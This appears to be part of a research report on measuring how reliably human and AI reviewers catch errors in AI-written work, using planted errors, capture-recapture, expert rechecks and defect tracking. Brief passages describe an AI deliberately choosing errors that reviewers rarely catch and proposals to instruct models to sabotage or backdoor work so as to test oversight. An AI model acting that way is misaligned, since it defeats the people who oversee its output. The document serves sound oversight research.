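The method assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If testers find real errors only half as often as planted ones, the 35 they found are 35% of the total, so there are 100 real errors and 65 remain. To make planted errors more like real ones, Tausworthe later suggested choosing lines of code at random and altering them in various ways.

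Mills also worked out how confident testers can be that a program has few errors. If they find all S planted errors and no more than E real ones, their confidence that the program contains at most E real errors is S ÷ (S + E + 1). For example, if they find all 99 planted errors and no real ones, they can be 99% confident that there are no real errors. If there were one, it would be one of 100 errors that are equally hard to find, and the chance that testers would find the other 99 first is 1 in 100.

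This confidence is low when few errors are planted. In an NBS example with 9 planted errors and a limit of 10 real ones, it is only 45%.

### How precise the hit rate is

The 70% in Mills's example is itself uncertain, because reviewers with a somewhat higher or lower detection probability could also have found 14 of 20. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate a range for a proportion. If h is the observed hit rate, S is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

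(h + z²/2S ± z√(h(1 − h)/S + z²/4S²)) ÷ (1 + z²/S)

The table applies this to three tests with the same hit rate. The last column shows how many real errors would remain if reviewers had found 35.

| Planted | Found | 95% interval for the hit rate | Real errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% | 6 to 38 |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 10 to 23 |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% | 12 to 19 |

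Even these ranges for the remaining errors are too narrow, because they ignore chance variation in how many real errors reviewers found. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many planted errors. A reviewer who finds all 20 planted errors could still plausibly have a detection probability of only 84%.

Comparing two hit rates takes more planted errors than estimating one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and one who catches 70%, an organisation would need about 350 planted errors for each reviewer.

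These calculations also assume that each planted error is a separate draw from the errors the organisation cares about. Using the same few errors repeatedly breaks this assumption. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 39% of silent-defect tasks, with a Wilson interval of 29% to 51%. But the tasks contained only six different defects, some much harder than others. If we treat those six as a sample of all possible silent defects, the interval is about 15% to 64%. Recruiting more participants would do little to narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of defects.

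Sensitivity (d′) is harder to estimate because it also depends on the false alarm rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes using planted errors to test whether people could still check work if their automated tools failed. Its example is a reviewer with a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which gives a d′ of 1.645. With 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.1.

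Adding 300 sound outputs would cut the standard error to 0.16, while adding 300 faulty ones would cut it only to 0.22. When false alarms are rare, a test counts few of them, so most of the uncertainty comes from the sound outputs. Conveniently, sound outputs need no planting and do no damage if left in by mistake, though somebody still has to verify that they are sound.

### Threat image projection at airports

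The largest precedent for planting errors is threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to scans of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport. The system planted threats in about 2.9% of bags, so the screeners must have inspected roughly 41 million bags. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

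Buser and colleagues first asked how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance.

To estimate reliability, they randomly split each screener's results into two halves and checked whether screeners who did well on one half also did well on the other. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the correlations. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, then gives the reliability of a longer test. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability:

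kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

This formula closely matched the reliabilities they measured for tests of different lengths. About 100 planted images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. As the average rose, screeners' scores bunched near the top, and by the last six months a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images. Reaching 0.9, which Buser and colleagues consider ideal when scores have consequences for individuals, would have taken 357 images in the first six months and 728 in the last, more than any screener saw in that period.

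They also tested whether scores on planted images predict how well screeners find real threats. Auditors regularly tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners, who caught 79% of them in 1,184 covert tests (1,194 in one place in the paper). Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.46 times the odds of passing a covert test (1.48 in the paper's text), after controlling for the type of item, the difficulty of the test and other factors. That is the difference between catching 79% of real items and catching about 85%.

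The planted images measure something relevant, but a screener's score on them only weakly predicts whether the screener will catch a particular item. The item's difficulty mattered much more. The odds of catching an item in the hardest covert tests were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, had found much less consistent scores for cabin baggage. The correlation between 333 screeners' hit rates on odd and even days was only 0.33 after seven months. This is partly because each set of days had only half of the images, but correcting for that with the Spearman–Brown formula would raise the correlation only to about 0.50. Correlations between consecutive periods of up to three months ranged from 0.32 to 0.58.

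Scores for checked baggage were much more reliable. Among 74 screeners, the correlation between scores on odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest two reasons for the difference. Cabin screeners caught nearly all of their planted images, so their scores barely differed, while the images for checked baggage were harder. The checked-baggage system also showed complete images of bags prepared in advance, so each bomb always appeared in the same place among the same objects. The cabin-baggage system added threats to images of whichever bag was being screened, so the same gun could be obvious in one bag and almost invisible in another.

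Prepared bags also let Hofer and Schwaninger measure false alarms for checked baggage, because half of the bags contained no threat. The cabin systems in both studies couldn't measure false alarms properly, because screeners also reject bags for legitimate reasons, such as a real prohibited item or too much liquid. Code review has the same problem when a reviewer flags a real error that nobody planted, which is another reason to include outputs known to be sound.

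Missing results will make the average hit rate too high if the groups that fail to report are also the ones that review badly. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no planted-image results in fiscal year 2013, partly because older machines couldn't upload them automatically and staff hadn't done it by hand.

### Ranking reviewers and estimating p

Reliability determines whether an airport can use a test to rank its screeners. Weighted coverage requires an accurate value of p, and a test can be good at ranking screeners but bad at estimating p, or the reverse.

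Suppose every reviewer on a team has a detection probability of exactly 0.8, and each sees 1,000 planted errors. Their scores would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points, but the reliability would be zero because all the differences between them would come from chance. If the planted errors were so easy that every reviewer scored 15 points higher than they would on real errors, the ranking could be perfectly reliable, but every estimate of p would be too high.

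In the airport data, the measurement error in screeners' hit rates fell over the four years, but reliability also fell because the real differences between screeners shrank even faster. An organisation that looked only at reliability would have wrongly concluded that its measurements were getting less precise.

A reliability of 0.7 also doesn't make an individual's score precise. A screener who catches 80 of 100 planted images has a 95% interval of 71% to 87%. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, therefore recommends using confidence intervals when the absolute level of performance matters. The interval accounts only for chance variation. Screeners at this airport did better on planted images than in covert tests, so a score of 90% on planted images doesn't mean that a screener catches 90% of real threats.

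The two aims also call for different libraries of planted errors. For ranking reviewers, it makes sense to drop errors that nearly everybody catches, since they don't separate good reviewers from bad ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, and US officials told GAO that they might replace images that screeners usually catch. But dropping easy errors makes an estimate of the average detection probability too low. Suppose half of an organisation's real errors are easy, with a detection probability of 0.95, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.45. The true average is 0.70, but the organisation will estimate 0.45 if it removes the easy errors from its library.

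An organisation could avoid this by keeping easy errors in the library and reporting each class separately. It could then plant more of the hard errors to compare reviewers, and weight the classes by their actual frequency to calculate p.

### What a full set of estimates would cost

Estimating p separately for every combination of reviewer, review time and error class requires a large number of reviews. Suppose a team has 5 reviewers, and the organisation wants estimates for 4 time bands and 3 error classes. That makes 60 combinations. At 100 planted errors per combination, the organisation needs 6,000 planted errors. If 3% of the items in the queue are planted, reviewers have to review 200,000 items.

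A reviewer who averages 20 minutes per item can finish 24 in an eight-hour day, and the team can finish 120. Reviewing 200,000 items would take them nearly seven years. By then, the AI system, the reviewers and the kinds of error would all have changed. Airports can measure detection this way because a screener inspects a bag in seconds.

Planting errors more often would be faster, but the measured hit rates would probably be higher than in everyday work because of the prevalence effect. Suppose 5% of ordinary outputs contain an error. If 3% of items in the queue are planted errors, the share of items with an error rises to about 8%. If 30% are planted, it rises to 33.5%. The team could then finish in about eight months, but reviewers would spend almost a third of their time on errors that the organisation made up.

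An organisation can estimate its overall weighted coverage without a precise p for every combination. It can plant errors at random across all its outputs, including those that nobody will open, and count how many are caught. Errors planted in unopened outputs count as misses. If the organisation plants errors in proportion to where it expects real ones, the share caught is a direct estimate of error-weighted coverage.

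With 600 planted errors, this estimate would have a 95% interval of at most about 4 percentage points either way. Planting that many at a 3% rate takes 20,000 outputs. With 100 planted errors in about 3,300 outputs, the interval would be about 10 points either way. That is enough to distinguish a 30% detection rate from a 90% one, a difference that can be missed when only review coverage is measured.

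The direct estimate applies only to the mix of reviewers, review times and errors in the test. If the team starts spending half as long on each output, the organisation has to run the test again. The estimate also doesn't show which reviewers or error classes caused a low figure. Overcoming either limitation requires separate estimates of p.

### Getting more from fewer planted errors

Partial pooling makes separate estimates cheaper by combining each reviewer's own results with the average for the group. Gan and Gan mention pooling across people as one way to get more precise estimates of how well checking skills last. A simple version is the beta-binomial model, which assumes that reviewers' detection probabilities are spread around an average, m, in a bell-like or skewed shape called a beta distribution. If a reviewer catches s of S planted errors, the pooled estimate of p is:

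(s + km) ÷ (S + k)

This is the hit rate the reviewer would have after seeing k extra planted errors and catching the average share of them. k should be larger when the reviewers are more alike.

Suppose five reviewers each see 20 planted errors of the same class under the same time limit. Together they catch 70 of 100, so m is 0.7.

| Reviewer | Caught out of 20 | Own hit rate | Pooled estimate |
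|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 90% | 82% |
| B | 16 | 80% | 76% |
| C | 14 | 70% | 70% |
| D | 12 | 60% | 64% |
| E | 10 | 50% | 58% |

The value of k is estimated from the spread of the scores. If all five reviewers had a detection probability of 0.7, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is about 16 points, which suggests that their true detection probabilities have a standard deviation of about 12 points. In a beta distribution, the square of this standard deviation equals m(1 − m) ÷ (k + 1), so k is about 13.

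Reviewer A's 90% probably reflects both skill and luck, so 82% is a better guess at how A would do on the next batch. Pooling makes the estimates about as precise as if each reviewer had seen 33 planted errors instead of 20.

How much this saves depends on how similar the reviewers are. With k at 13, it still takes 87 planted errors to match the precision of 100. But if reviewers' true detection probabilities have a standard deviation of only 5 points, k is 83 and 17 planted errors are enough. If this held for all 60 combinations, the organisation would need 1,020 planted errors and 34,000 reviewed items, instead of 6,000 and 200,000.

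Pooling all 60 combinations towards a single average would assume that they are similar, but a ten-second review of a logic error has little in common with a twenty-minute review of a typing slip. A hierarchical model first estimates how detection varies with time and error class, then pools the remaining differences. In its simplest form, it adds an overall level and an effect for each reviewer, time band and error class, on a scale that keeps p between 0 and 1. For the team of five, this means estimating 10 independent numbers instead of 60.

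This simple form assumes that the difference in difficulty between error classes is the same for every reviewer, and that extra time helps equally with every class. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, since reviewers have different strengths and extra time helps more with some errors than with others. The model can include such differences, but each one requires more data.

Pooling also assumes that, before seeing the results, the organisation has no reason to expect one reviewer to differ from the rest. For this reason, an AI reviewer shouldn't be pooled with people, and a new trainee probably shouldn't be pooled with experts. With only five reviewers, k is very uncertain, so the organisation should try several plausible values or use a full Bayesian model, which includes the uncertainty about k in its intervals.

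The most serious risk is that pooling hides a reviewer who isn't really reviewing. Suppose a sixth person approves almost everything unread and catches 1 of 20 planted errors. With m at 0.7 and k at 13, the pooled estimate is 31%, six times the person's own hit rate of 5%. Including this person when estimating k would lower k and reduce the distortion, but the organisation should still look at the unpooled hit rates. It can also set aside some of the planted errors and check whether the pooled estimates predict reviewers' hit rates on them better than the unpooled ones.

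## Whether planted errors stand for real ones

If we use the hit rate on planted errors as p, we assume, as Mills's method does, that reviewers catch real errors at the same rate. This wasn't quite true of the airport screeners, who did better on planted images than in covert tests. When the assumption fails, planting more errors makes the estimate of p more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, or they may look out of place. The library they are drawn from may be full of mistakes that an older AI model made and the current one doesn't. Some real errors are of kinds that nobody thought to plant, and an AI trying to hide an error would choose one that reviewers tend to miss.

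### Errors that look planted

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to judge 600 X-ray images that contained a planted threat. At least 12 screeners rated each image on seven-point scales. In 24% of the images, the average rating indicated an artifact, meaning the threat was in an unlikely place or at an odd angle. In 26%, the scenario was unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where anyone would see it. At least one of these flaws appeared in 34% of the images.

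The flaws were more common when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%). A tray with a wallet in it has far fewer plausible places for a knife than a crowded bag does.

The hit rate is probably still useful despite these flaws. The airport's average hit rate on planted images was 88%. If screeners caught all 34 flawed images in every 100, they caught 54 of the other 66, or 82%. So the flaws could inflate the hit rate by about 6 percentage points at most, compared with a library of realistic images. The screeners in the study had also just had an hour's introduction to artifacts and were looking for them, so they may notice fewer at work. But images without visible flaws might still be easier to spot than what a real attacker would pack. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners catch,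 but is still suitable for comparing screeners.

Reviewers might recognise that an error in AI-written code was planted because its style differs from that of the surrounding lines, or because it is in a part of the program that the task didn't require changing. An organisation could check for this by showing reviewers a mixture of planted and real errors and asking which are planted. If they do no better than chance, they at least can't be catching the planted errors by recognising them as planted.

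The most realistic errors to plant are ones the AI system has actually made. An organisation can save faulty outputs from its AI system and put them back in the queue for a different reviewer. But somebody must have found these errors already, so the collection will lack the ones that are hardest to find. It will also become outdated as the AI system changes.

Planting errors can also raise the hit rate by itself, because of the prevalence effect, but this distorts the estimate only if the planting stops. Airports plant threats continuously, partly to keep screeners alert, and a screener made more alert by planted bombs should also be more alert to real ones. An organisation that plants errors for one month and applies that month's hit rate to the rest of the year will probably overestimate p.

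### Why each error class needs its own p

A library of realistic errors can still produce misleading results if it has the wrong mix of errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people, mostly without relevant expertise, checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the figures themselves and modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made in an earlier project. Experts had already established the correct answers.

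Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But when spotting an error required understanding the rules about what counts as a company's emissions, they caught only 31%, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

The 31% is a rough figure and may depend largely on one difficult table, because only four of the seven scored tables always contained an error, and there were four types of error. Recognising one figure as correct required knowing about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and just 21% of participants accepted it. So participants seem to have been poor at judging conceptual questions in general, not just reluctant to flag errors.

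Suppose an AI system makes 60 slips and 40 conceptual errors in every thousand outputs, and reviewers catch 82% of the slips and 31% of the conceptual errors. Their overall p is 62%. A new model then makes a tenth as many slips but just as many conceptual errors. There are now 46 errors, reviewers catch about 17 of them, and p falls to 38%. An organisation that kept using its old library of planted errors would still measure 62%, because the reviewers are as good as before at catching each kind of error.

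As AI systems improve, slips will probably become rarer first, so a single p is likely to become too high over time. With a separate p for each class, the organisation only has to update the mix of classes. Even separate figures are averages, because reviewers' resolution rates in *Looks Fine to Me* ranged from 8% to 75% across six silent defects that might all count as one class.

The experiment also varied the work that follows a flag. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and the other half only had to click. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. If a planted error disappears as soon as a reviewer flags it, while a real one leads to an hour of discussion with the developer, reviewers who have learned to recognise planted errors may flag them more readily than real ones. The test should therefore require the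 same work for both until the reviewer has finished.

### Evidence from artificial bugs

For decades, software testers have studied whether artificial errors resemble real ones. To measure the quality of a set of automated tests, they make many altered copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small change such as replacing "less than" with "greater than" or deleting a line. The share of mutants that fail a test is the mutation score.

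*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared 230,000 mutants (planted errors) with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, the researchers took the project's tests and added one that exposes the fault. They considered the fault coupled to mutants if the added test also caught mutants that the other tests had missed, which happened for 262 of the 357 faults (73%).

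They examined the other 95 by hand. They thought improving the usual types of change would cover 25 of these faults, and new types would cover another 7. One program, for example, looked for the first dot in a name when it needed the last, and another didn't escape text before putting it on a web page. For the remaining 63 faults, nearly 18% of the total, they saw no obvious type of change that would work.

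If 18% of an organisation's real errors have no counterpart in its library, and reviewers catch 30% of those and 70% of the rest, the true p is 63% rather than the measured 70%. That difference would be tolerable, but 18% could be too low, because Just and colleagues could study only faults that somebody had found, fixed and written a test for. They started with 1,179 apparent bug fixes and had to discard more than two thirds of them.

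Planted errors match real ones less well under stricter definitions of resemblance. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compares 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults, taking into account how many tests fail and why. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and about half of the faults had at least one such mutant. An organisation that planted random mutants would therefore mostly plant errors that behave differently from known real ones.

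Artificial errors aren't always easier to catch than real ones. Andrews (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) likewise warns that hand-planted faults can make tests look worse than they are. People asked to plant a bug may try to make it hard to find. An organisation therefore can't treat its hit rate on planted errors as an upper limit on p without checking.

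Researchers also disagree about whether tests that catch more mutants catch more real faults. Just and colleagues found a significant correlation, even after accounting for how much of the code the tests ran. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) found only weak correlations, although choosing the tests with the highest mutation scores did significantly improve fault detection.

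*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the analysis with about 100,000 tests written by 11 AI models. Models with higher average mutation scores also caught more real bugs. The correlation was 0.86, but it is based on only 13 data points (two of the models ran in two modes). Among sets of tests by the same model, the correlation was weak.

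All of these studies are about automated tests, which run the code, while reviewers mostly read it. The difference could matter a lot, because a one-character change and a missing block of code may produce the same test result but look different to a reader. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) cites research showing that a typical real fault involves more of the code's text than a mutant does.

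Zhao and colleagues also describe a problem that probably affects readers as much as tests. One of the bugs in their study was in a function that should treat two pieces of text as equal if they have the same contents, even if the program stores them differently. When they gave an AI model the correct function, it wrote a test for this behaviour. When they gave it the faulty function, it wrote a test that required the wrong answer, because it had worked out what the code was supposed to do from the code itself.

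A reviewer can make the same mistake as the AI system, and planted errors make that mistake unusually easy to avoid. If someone changes one line of a sound output, the tests, the comments and the rest of the code will all contradict that line. But if an AI system misunderstood the task, its code, tests and comments may agree with each other and all be wrong. To imitate this kind of error, an organisation could give the AI a subtly wrong version of the task and the reviewer the right one.

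AI can also help write more realistic planted errors. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) adapts language models using mutants coupled to real bugs, so that the models learn to produce similar mutants. Less is known about machine learning code, and this gap matters for companies that delegate AI research to AI. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), nobody had previously made a systematic study of whether mutants represent real faults in such code.

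### Errors that an AI chooses

Using an average p assumes that errors occur regardless of what reviewers are good at catching. An AI system that deliberately inserted an error would presumably choose a type that reviewers rarely catch. If the four types in *Bias in the Loop* were equally common, participants' average p would be 67%. If the AI knew which type they caught least often, p would be 31% or less, because the AI could also pick the hardest example of that type.

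It makes more sense to have an AI system plant deliberate errors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest instructing a model to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate evaluation results, and then measuring how often the company's normal oversight catches it. The test would run in a copy of the company's systems to prevent real damage, but that makes it less realistic. It also doesn't measure how often a model would attempt sabotage without instructions. This matters less for estimating p, which assumes the error has been made. However, if the model doesn't try hard to follow the instruction, the test would overstate how well reviewers catch sabotage.

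### Comparing two reviewers

An organisation can also estimate p from real errors alone. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, check the same outputs without seeing each other's findings. A finds 30 errors, B finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. B's list can then replace planted errors as a test of A. A caught 18 of the 24 errors on it, so A's estimated p is 0.75. Likewise, B caught 18 of A's 30, so B's estimated p is 0.6.

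If A's 30 errors are 75% of all the errors, there must be about 40. In general, if the reviewers find a and b errors and share m of them, the estimated total is:

N = ab ÷ m

This is capture-recapture again. A and B found 36 different errors between them, so by this estimate only about 4 remain.

The estimate assumes that the errors B found are no easier for A to catch than the errors B missed, which is usually false. Suppose there are really 60 errors. Twenty are easy, and each reviewer catches 90% of them. The other 40 are hard, and A catches 30% of them while B catches 15%. A then finds 18 + 12 = 30 errors, and B finds 18 + 6 = 24. Both catch 16.2 of the easy errors and 1.8 of the hard ones, or 18 in total. These are the same counts as before, but A's true p is 0.5, and 24 errors remain instead of the estimated 4.

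Reviewers who specialise cause the opposite problem. If A looks for security flaws and B looks for arithmetic mistakes, they will find few of the same errors, and the formula will overestimate the number of errors and underestimate p. People and AI reviewers tend to notice different things, so comparing their lists could have this effect. False alarms also lower the estimate of p. If B's list contained another 6 items that weren't errors, A's apparent p would fall from 0.75 to 18 ÷ 30, or 0.6, so somebody has to verify both lists.

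*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models that allow some errors to be harder to find than others. One of these, the jackknife, uses the number of errors that only one reviewer found, since many such errors suggest that there are others nobody found. With two reviewers, its simplest version adds half of this number to the total found. In the example, 18 errors appear on only one list, so the estimate is 36 + 9 = 45, which is closer to the true total of 60 but still too low. More reviewers help, but *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that capture-recapture needs at least four inspectors to give suitable estimates, which is more than most organisations will assign to one piece of work.

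*Context Engineering* (2026) uses capture-recapture to interpret repeated reviews of work that Claude had built, and concludes that two or three structured passes catch nearly all defects. But reviews can stop finding new defects even when some remain, if those are of a kind that none of the reviewers can see. This is a serious possibility when the reviewers are AI models with similar blind spots.

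### Checking a random sample again

An organisation can use one ordinary reviewer and then an expert with much more time, instead of two ordinary reviewers. It draws a random sample of approved outputs, and the expert examines each without knowing who approved it or how long the review took.

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs, correctly flag 30 that contain an error and approve the other 970. An expert rechecks 200 of the approved outputs and finds errors in 4. That suggests about 19 of the 970 are faulty, so the reviewers caught about 30 of 49 faulty outputs, or 61%.

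This method uses the AI system's real errors in their real proportions, so there is no risk that they look planted. If the sample includes outputs that nobody reviewed, the method also provides the error rates needed for the weights. The main drawback is that the expert spends most of the time on sound outputs. At an hour each, the 200 outputs would take five weeks of full-time work and turn up only four errors. The 95% interval for the share of approved outputs with an error runs from 0.8% to 5%, so the reviewers' p could be anywhere from about 38% to 80%. Sampling more heavily from risky outputs, and correcting for this in the calculation, would make better use of the expert's time.

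The expert will miss errors too. If the expert catches 80% of what the reviewers missed, about 24 of the 970 outputs are faulty, and the reviewers' p is 55%. The expert's p on these errors is probably lower than usual, because the reviewers have already caught the easy ones.

A modest amount of expert review can still help correct the hit rates measured with planted errors. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors but expert review suggests that they catch about 60% of real ones, the organisation can multiply its hit rates for planted errors by 0.75. It could then use planted errors to track changes from month to month and repeat the expert review occasionally, particularly after changing AI models. The correction would be as uncertain as the expert's estimate, and a single factor may not suit every error class.

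### Counting defects found later

Some of the errors that reviewers miss also turn up later. Krutauz and colleagues describe an early example, Fagan's 1976 study of an IBM system. Inspections found 38 defects per thousand lines of code, and unit tests then found another 8. Inspection was credited with 82% of all the defects found, which is close to 38 ÷ 46.

Like the Personal Software Process figures, this share is too high if some defects were never found. If the tests caught half of the defects the inspections missed, another 8 per thousand lines remained, and the inspections caught 38 of 54, or 70%.

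Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies keep this kind of record for AI-written code, analyses of experiments and logs of training-run monitoring. For a random selection of outputs, the company would record what kind of human review each one had, how much AI helped, and what defects were found, how serious they were and when they were found. For each level of oversight, it would then report the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find. They call these oversight effectiveness retrospectives and consider them the most laborious of their proposed measures of oversight.

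They point out that people may disagree about what counts as a defect, especially in research, where a mistake may surface only long after publication. Later checks may also be better at catching human errors than AI ones. And an AI system that is trying to avoid detection would keep trying after the review was over.

Comparing levels of oversight can mislead in the same way as comparing review times, because risky work tends to get more careful review. Random assignment would solve this too. Suppose a company leaves a random set of low-risk outputs unreviewed, and 4% of them turn out to have a defect within six months, compared with 1.6% of similar outputs that it reviewed. Review then removed 60% of the defects that would have surfaced, which is an estimate of p. The estimate holds even if some defects never surface, as long as the ones reviewers miss are as likely to surface as the ones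 they catch would have been.

### What flat defect rates can hide

Without random assignment, later defects are much weaker evidence about review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

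The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. If people had been catching many errors that AI reviewers miss, more errors should have escaped review.

The available signs didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to fix their AI-written work soon after merging it. Within seven days of an AI-written pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But people who use AI a lot may simply be busier, so the researchers used new features as a placebo, since a faulty pull request shouldn't lead its author to build more features.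 Authors were also 4.8 points more likely to open one of those. He and colleagues put the excess of fixes over the placebo at 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, neither of which was statistically significant. (Subtracting the two separate seven-day estimates gives 0.5.)

This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. It does not show that reviewers, human or AI, are catching as many errors as before.

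One reason is that the seven-day result is imprecise. Its p-value of 0.78 implies a 95% interval of roughly 2 points either side of 0.3. Suppose 5% of pull requests contain an error, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in ordinary ones but only 30% in AI-written ones. Errors would escape in 2% of ordinary pull requests and 3.5% of AI-written ones. If authors fixed a third of these errors within a week, such fixes would be half a point more common for AI-written pull requests, a difference the study couldn't distinguish from zero.

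The comparison is also between AI-written pull requests and others by the same author in the same month. If reviewers had started to skim everything, review would have worsened equally for both groups and the excess would still be zero.

The share of reverted changes does cover the period when review thinned out, but like the defect counts for Qt and VTK, it also depends on how many errors there were to catch. If 5% of pull requests contain an error and p is 0.6, errors get past review in 2% of them. If better models reduce the error rate to 2.5% and p falls to 0.2, errors still get past review in 2%. Reverts also require somebody to notice the problem, which may take longer when fewer people have read the code.

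One figure in the study could even support the opposite conclusion. He and colleagues estimate that, at the company's April 2026 levels of AI use, AI had increased bug fixes per developer 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or repairing new ones that reviewers had missed. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell which.

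## What a credible public figure would require

Any organisation that publishes its weighted coverage should also publish a margin of error. In the example that gave 29%, reviewers checked 400 outputs carefully, skimmed 500 and left 100 unopened. Suppose the detection probabilities came from a small test in which reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted errors when they checked carefully and 2 of 20 when they skimmed. The 95% Wilson intervals would then be 39% to 78% for careful checks and 3% to 30% for skimming.

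Using both lower limits and then both upper limits would give a range of 17% to 46% for weighted coverage. This is too wide, because the two estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction at once. A better method multiplies each estimate's distance from its lower limit by that group's share of the outputs, then takes the square root of the sum of squares:

√((0.4 × 0.213)² + (0.5 × 0.072)²) = 0.093

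This puts the lower limit at about 20%, and the same calculation with the upper limits gives 41%. With ten times as many planted errors and the same hit rates, the interval would be 26% to 33%.

The small test would be nearly useless for tracking progress. If an organisation ran it every quarter, two results would have to differ by about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant, so a rise from 29% to 35% after a training course could easily be luck. With ten times as many planted errors, a difference of 5 points would be enough.

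These intervals assume that reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an expert's recheck suggests they catch real errors only three quarters as often. Weighted coverage is then about 22%. The recheck is imprecise, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about a half to 1. Combining both sources of uncertainty gives an interval of roughly 12% to 34%.

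The choice of weights can matter just as much. In the earlier examples, the same reviews caught from 16.6% to 41% of the errors, depending on which outputs contained them. No margin of error covers this variation, so the organisation has to say which weights it used and where they came from.

### Ways to inflate the figure

An organisation could get a better figure without improving its reviews. The true figure is 29% in every row of this table.

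| What the organisation does | Assumption | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Logs idle time as review | Half of the skimmed outputs stay open long enough to count as carefully checked | 42% |
| Lets planted errors leak | Reviewers recognise a quarter of them | 44% |
| Flags outputs unread | Reviewers flag 40% of the skimmed outputs that they would otherwise have accepted | 47% |
| Drops the unopened outputs | They no longer count as part of the work | 32% |
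| Drops the skimmed outputs too | It calls them low-risk | 60% |
| Tests only its best reviewers | They catch 80% of errors in careful checks, when the average is 60% | 37% |
| Publishes only its best quarter | It runs the small test four times a year | 35% on average |

Several of these could happen by accident, without anyone intending to deceive.

Idle time inflates the figure only if the organisation takes its detection probabilities from an older measurement, so padding review time won't raise the figure if the organisation keeps remeasuring. If it plants new errors at random among the reviews that its logs class as careful, that group now includes the 250 misclassified reviews. The group's hit rate therefore falls from 60% to 41%, and weighted coverage returns to 29%.

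Leaks are harder to rule out. It helps to use each planted error only once, or to compare how often reviewers catch new and reused ones, since a large gap suggests that they recognise the old ones. AI reviewers could recognise them too, because planted errors left in a company's code or records could end up in a later model's training data.

Planted errors can also be too easy to catch, so someone without a stake in the result should choose them. The organisation could fix the mix of error classes before the test and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. This would stop people from quietly removing the errors that reviewers missed, but not from choosing easy errors at the start.

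Publishing the false alarm rate would expose indiscriminate flagging. In the table's example, reviewers would wrongly flag about 190 sound outputs. But reviewers could flag more readily only during tests, so it is also worth comparing the share of ordinary outputs they flag during tests with the share they flag at other times.

The total should come from a record that the review team doesn't control, such as the list of all code changes merged that quarter, so that the team can't drop outputs from the count. Any exclusions should be listed with the number of outputs each one removes. Otherwise, an open-source project could leave out its busiest accounts, which Bodkin and colleagues found get much less human review than others.

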